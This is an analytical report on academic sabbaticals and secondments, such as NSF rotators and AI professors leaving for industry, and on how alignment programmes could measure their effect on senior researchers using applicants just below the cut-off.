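People who spent the sabbatical abroad gained more resources while away than those who stayed in their own country, but only those who went abroad reported greater losses after returning than before leaving. A Canadian professor who moves to Berkeley for a year may therefore find the semester after returning harder than the move itself, and might do well to negotiate a light teaching load for that semester before leaving.

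### Academics on loan to a funder

Better evidence about grants comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research outside medicine. Since 1970 it has borrowed academics, known as rotators, to run its reviews of grant proposals and help decide which to fund. Most stay for one or two years. In 2016 they made up 28% of its scientific staff.

Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein (2019), in *Learning by seconding*, asked whether these loans benefit the department that lends the professor. They looked at colleagues who had received no NSF money in the five years before the rotator left, and added up the grants those colleagues won in the five years after the rotator returned. They compared them with scientists without NSF money in departments that had no rotator but were in the same field and had similar sizes and citation records. This method, called difference-in-differences,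 compares the change in one group with the change in the other.

The rotators' colleagues later raised an average of $201,505 each, against $69,169 in the comparison group. After adjusting for other differences, Kolympiris and colleagues estimated that having a rotator increased the amount raised by about $138,000 per colleague. Most of the increase came in the second and third years after the rotator returned. In interviews, rotators described telling colleagues which topics the agency wanted to fund, reading drafts and explaining how the process worked.

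Kolympiris and colleagues found no evidence of influence or bias, such as NSF staff doing favours for a former workmate. They looked at rotators who had moved to a different university after their time at the agency, and compared the funding of the rotators' old and new colleagues. Grants won by rotators' colleagues in 2009 also led to about as many papers and citations as other grants from that year. These results make favouritism unlikely, though the final analysis included the departments of only 37 rotators, because many universities did not publish full enough career histories.

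Kolympiris and colleagues report that almost all rotators return to their home university, but do not give a percentage. This may reassure universities considering an alignment secondment, though the return rate could well be lower for leaves at AI companies, because an open-ended company offer is more tempting than a fixed-term job at a public agency.

#### A trap for before-and-after studies

Comparing a researcher's output before and after a sabbatical can mislead, because their research may already have slowed before they left, as the rotators' had. Earlier in their careers, the rotators had published slightly more than their colleagues, but in the five years before they went to the NSF, they published 8.59 articles on average, while their colleagues published 23.18. Kolympiris and colleagues conclude from the interviews that the secondment then usually reduced the rotators' research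 further, at least in the short term.

If professors tend to take leave when their research is already slowing, comparing their output before and after the leave can mislead in either direction. Their output might have recovered without the leave, or a decline that continued afterward might have begun before it. A fair comparison needs professors who did not take leave but whose output had recently changed in the same way.

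#### What a returning alignment researcher could pass on

Part of the NSF result should carry over to alignment. The effect grew by around $13,000 for each year the rotator had worked at the university, probably because long-serving professors know more people and their colleagues trust their advice. This supports sending established researchers rather than new arrivals. Kolympiris and colleagues also found stronger effects in fast-moving and interdisciplinary fields, and alignment is both.

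Other results are less favourable. Colleagues gained more when their research overlapped with the rotator's, and a chemist who returns from a year of alignment research may have nobody in the department who can use what they learned. Knowledge of how a funder makes decisions is also unusually easy to turn into money, so a year spent helping an alignment funder assess proposals would resemble the NSF scheme much more closely than a year of research at Constellation would.

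Junior colleagues may gain the most from a returning professor. Hoenen and Kolympiris, in *The value of insiders as mentors*, report that rotators' experience also benefits early-career academics. The host can gain too. Lab Manager describes research by Linus Dahlander and others in which people seconded to the NSF chose more innovative ideas and influenced permanent staff to do the same. A visiting professor could be worth having at AISI for that reason, even if their own research didn't change.

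### What students lose when professors go to companies

The best-known comparison study of departures, Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), found that when AI professors leave for industry, students at their universities create fewer AI start-ups and raise less money for them. The July 2022 version of the paper explains their method.

Gofman and Jin searched LinkedIn for AI professors, using job titles and the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three major AI conferences. After removing people who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post, they had 4,086 profiles. They checked each one for a move from a university to a company, or for a company job added alongside the university post. They found 211 departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 141 of them complete and 70 partial. In 62 cases the professor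 founded a start-up, and in the rest the professor joined a company. A check at four universities suggested that the search found about 71% of AI professors, so the true number of departures was probably higher.

They calculated the share of AI professors who left each university each year and compared it with the later careers of students, including 504 who founded AI companies after graduating between 2010 and 2018. Departures of tenured professors four to six years before a student graduated mattered most. One standard deviation in that measure is a loss of 1.2% of the AI faculty per year, or roughly one tenured professor every three years from a group of 28. An increase of that size went with nearly 5% fewer founders and 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million less per start-up.

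#### Whether the departures were the cause

Gofman and Jin argue against a common cause, such as a weak local economy, for both the loss of professors and the drop in founders. They compared each university with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as being close to Silicon Valley. They found no effect on students who founded other kinds of information-technology companies, although a general decline should have hurt those too. Also, 87% of the AI founders set up their companies in a different city from their university.

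Gofman and Jin prefer the explanation that students learned less. Departures before a student enrolled did more harm than departures during the degree, when the professor could already have taught the student something. The effect was concentrated among master's and doctoral students and among universities that lost experts in deep learning. They also considered whether the best students had started going elsewhere, but found no fall in the number of doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships.

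The arguments are good, but they don't rule out that a decline in a university's AI group could have caused both the professors to leave and the students to learn less. The comparison with companies in other parts of information technology would not reveal this, because the decline would not affect them. Gofman and Jin control for the computer science department's ranking, but this helps only if the ranking reflects the decline soon enough.

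Start-ups are also an odd measure for alignment, because a student who joined an alignment team instead of founding a company would count as a loss in this study. The finding that still applies is that advanced students depend on particular professors, and that the damage can appear years after a professor has gone. Students in a statistics department could be harmed in a similar way if its only expert on causal inference spent three years at an AI company.

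### Whether a temporary or partial absence does the same harm

Studies of moves to industry tend to count leaves and resignations together. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), a working paper on AI researchers who move to companies, opens with Geoffrey Hinton's move from Toronto to Google, then cites Fei-Fei Li's leave from Stanford as part of the same trend. Gofman and Jin's main measure also combines complete and partial departures. Under their rules, a professor whose profile showed a temporary company job alongside an unbroken university post, as Duvenaud's CV does, would presumably count as a partial departure even after returning full-time.

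Gofman did report separately on professors who held university and company jobs at the same time. In *The AI brain drain* (2021), a blog post about follow-up work on an earlier draft, he wrote that partial departures harmed students more than complete ones. His explanation is that a company job distracts professors from teaching, and the university can't hire a full-time replacement while they remain on the payroll. The most prominent professors are also the most likely to negotiate this arrangement, so students may simply be losing better teachers.

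This is the most direct evidence here against part-time affiliations, but its weight is hard to judge. Gofman's post gives no figures, and the draft it was based on covered 363 founders from 69 universities, a smaller sample than in the later paper. The finding also concerns professors who already taught AI. When Grosse spends part of his week at Anthropic, machine learning students may see less of him, but his own doctoral students gain a supervisor who knows what an AI company's alignment researchers are working on.

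The same post suggests replacing departing professors with people of similar standing. When a university did this after a professor had left completely, Gofman found no measurable effect on start-ups. Replacing the professor with someone untenured or from a lower-ranked university made the effect worse. A one-semester sabbatical causes less trouble because the department can postpone the professor's specialist courses. An open-ended part-time post is harder to cover, which is a good argument for UT Austin's rule that professors must eventually return full-time or permanently give up part of their post.

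Professors may also find it harder to get posts shared between a company and a university. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some academics see no change in how common these posts are. Others, including Bari, a professor at New York University, think they have become less common because companies now offer millions of dollars for full-time commitment. If he is right, more professors will have to choose between temporary leave and resignation.

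### A comparison that alignment programmes could make

PrincInt's alumni count and Constellation's testimonials leave out the people each programme turned down. Those people are the natural comparison group, because they also wanted to work on alignment and had enough experience to apply. The simplest useful study would spend three years following both the accepted applicants and those the selection committee almost chose.

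The programme would rank its senior applicants as usual and keep the ranking. It would then follow everyone offered a place, including people who declined, and a similar number from just below the cut-off. Leaving out those who declined would make the programme look better than it was, since the keenest applicants are the most likely to accept. Each year it would record each person's post, the share of their working time they spend on alignment, and their output in both alignment and their home field. A count of doctoral students working on alignment would also be useful.

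Three years is about the shortest sensible follow-up period. A professor needs time to finish a first alignment paper and start a second, and at the NSF, colleagues' grants rose mainly in the second and third years after the rotator's return. The programme could collect positions and publications from public web pages, so the results would still include people who stopped answering emails. It would need to ask participants only what share of their time they spend on alignment.

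The main difficulty is small samples. Suppose that after three years 40% of accepted applicants spend at least a day a week on alignment, compared with 20% of near-misses. With 20 people in each group, that is eight people compared with four. The margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about plus or minus 28 points, so the programme might have had no effect. With 80 in each group, the margin would fall to about 14 points, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. No programme is likely to host 80 professors soon, so several would have to use the same questions and pool their answers.

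The committee also rates near-misses slightly below the applicants it accepts, and some near-misses will find a place elsewhere. Recording which other programmes they attend would address the second problem. To address the first, a committee that cannot separate two applicants for the last place could draw lots between them. Over several years and several programmes, those draws would add up to a small randomized experiment.
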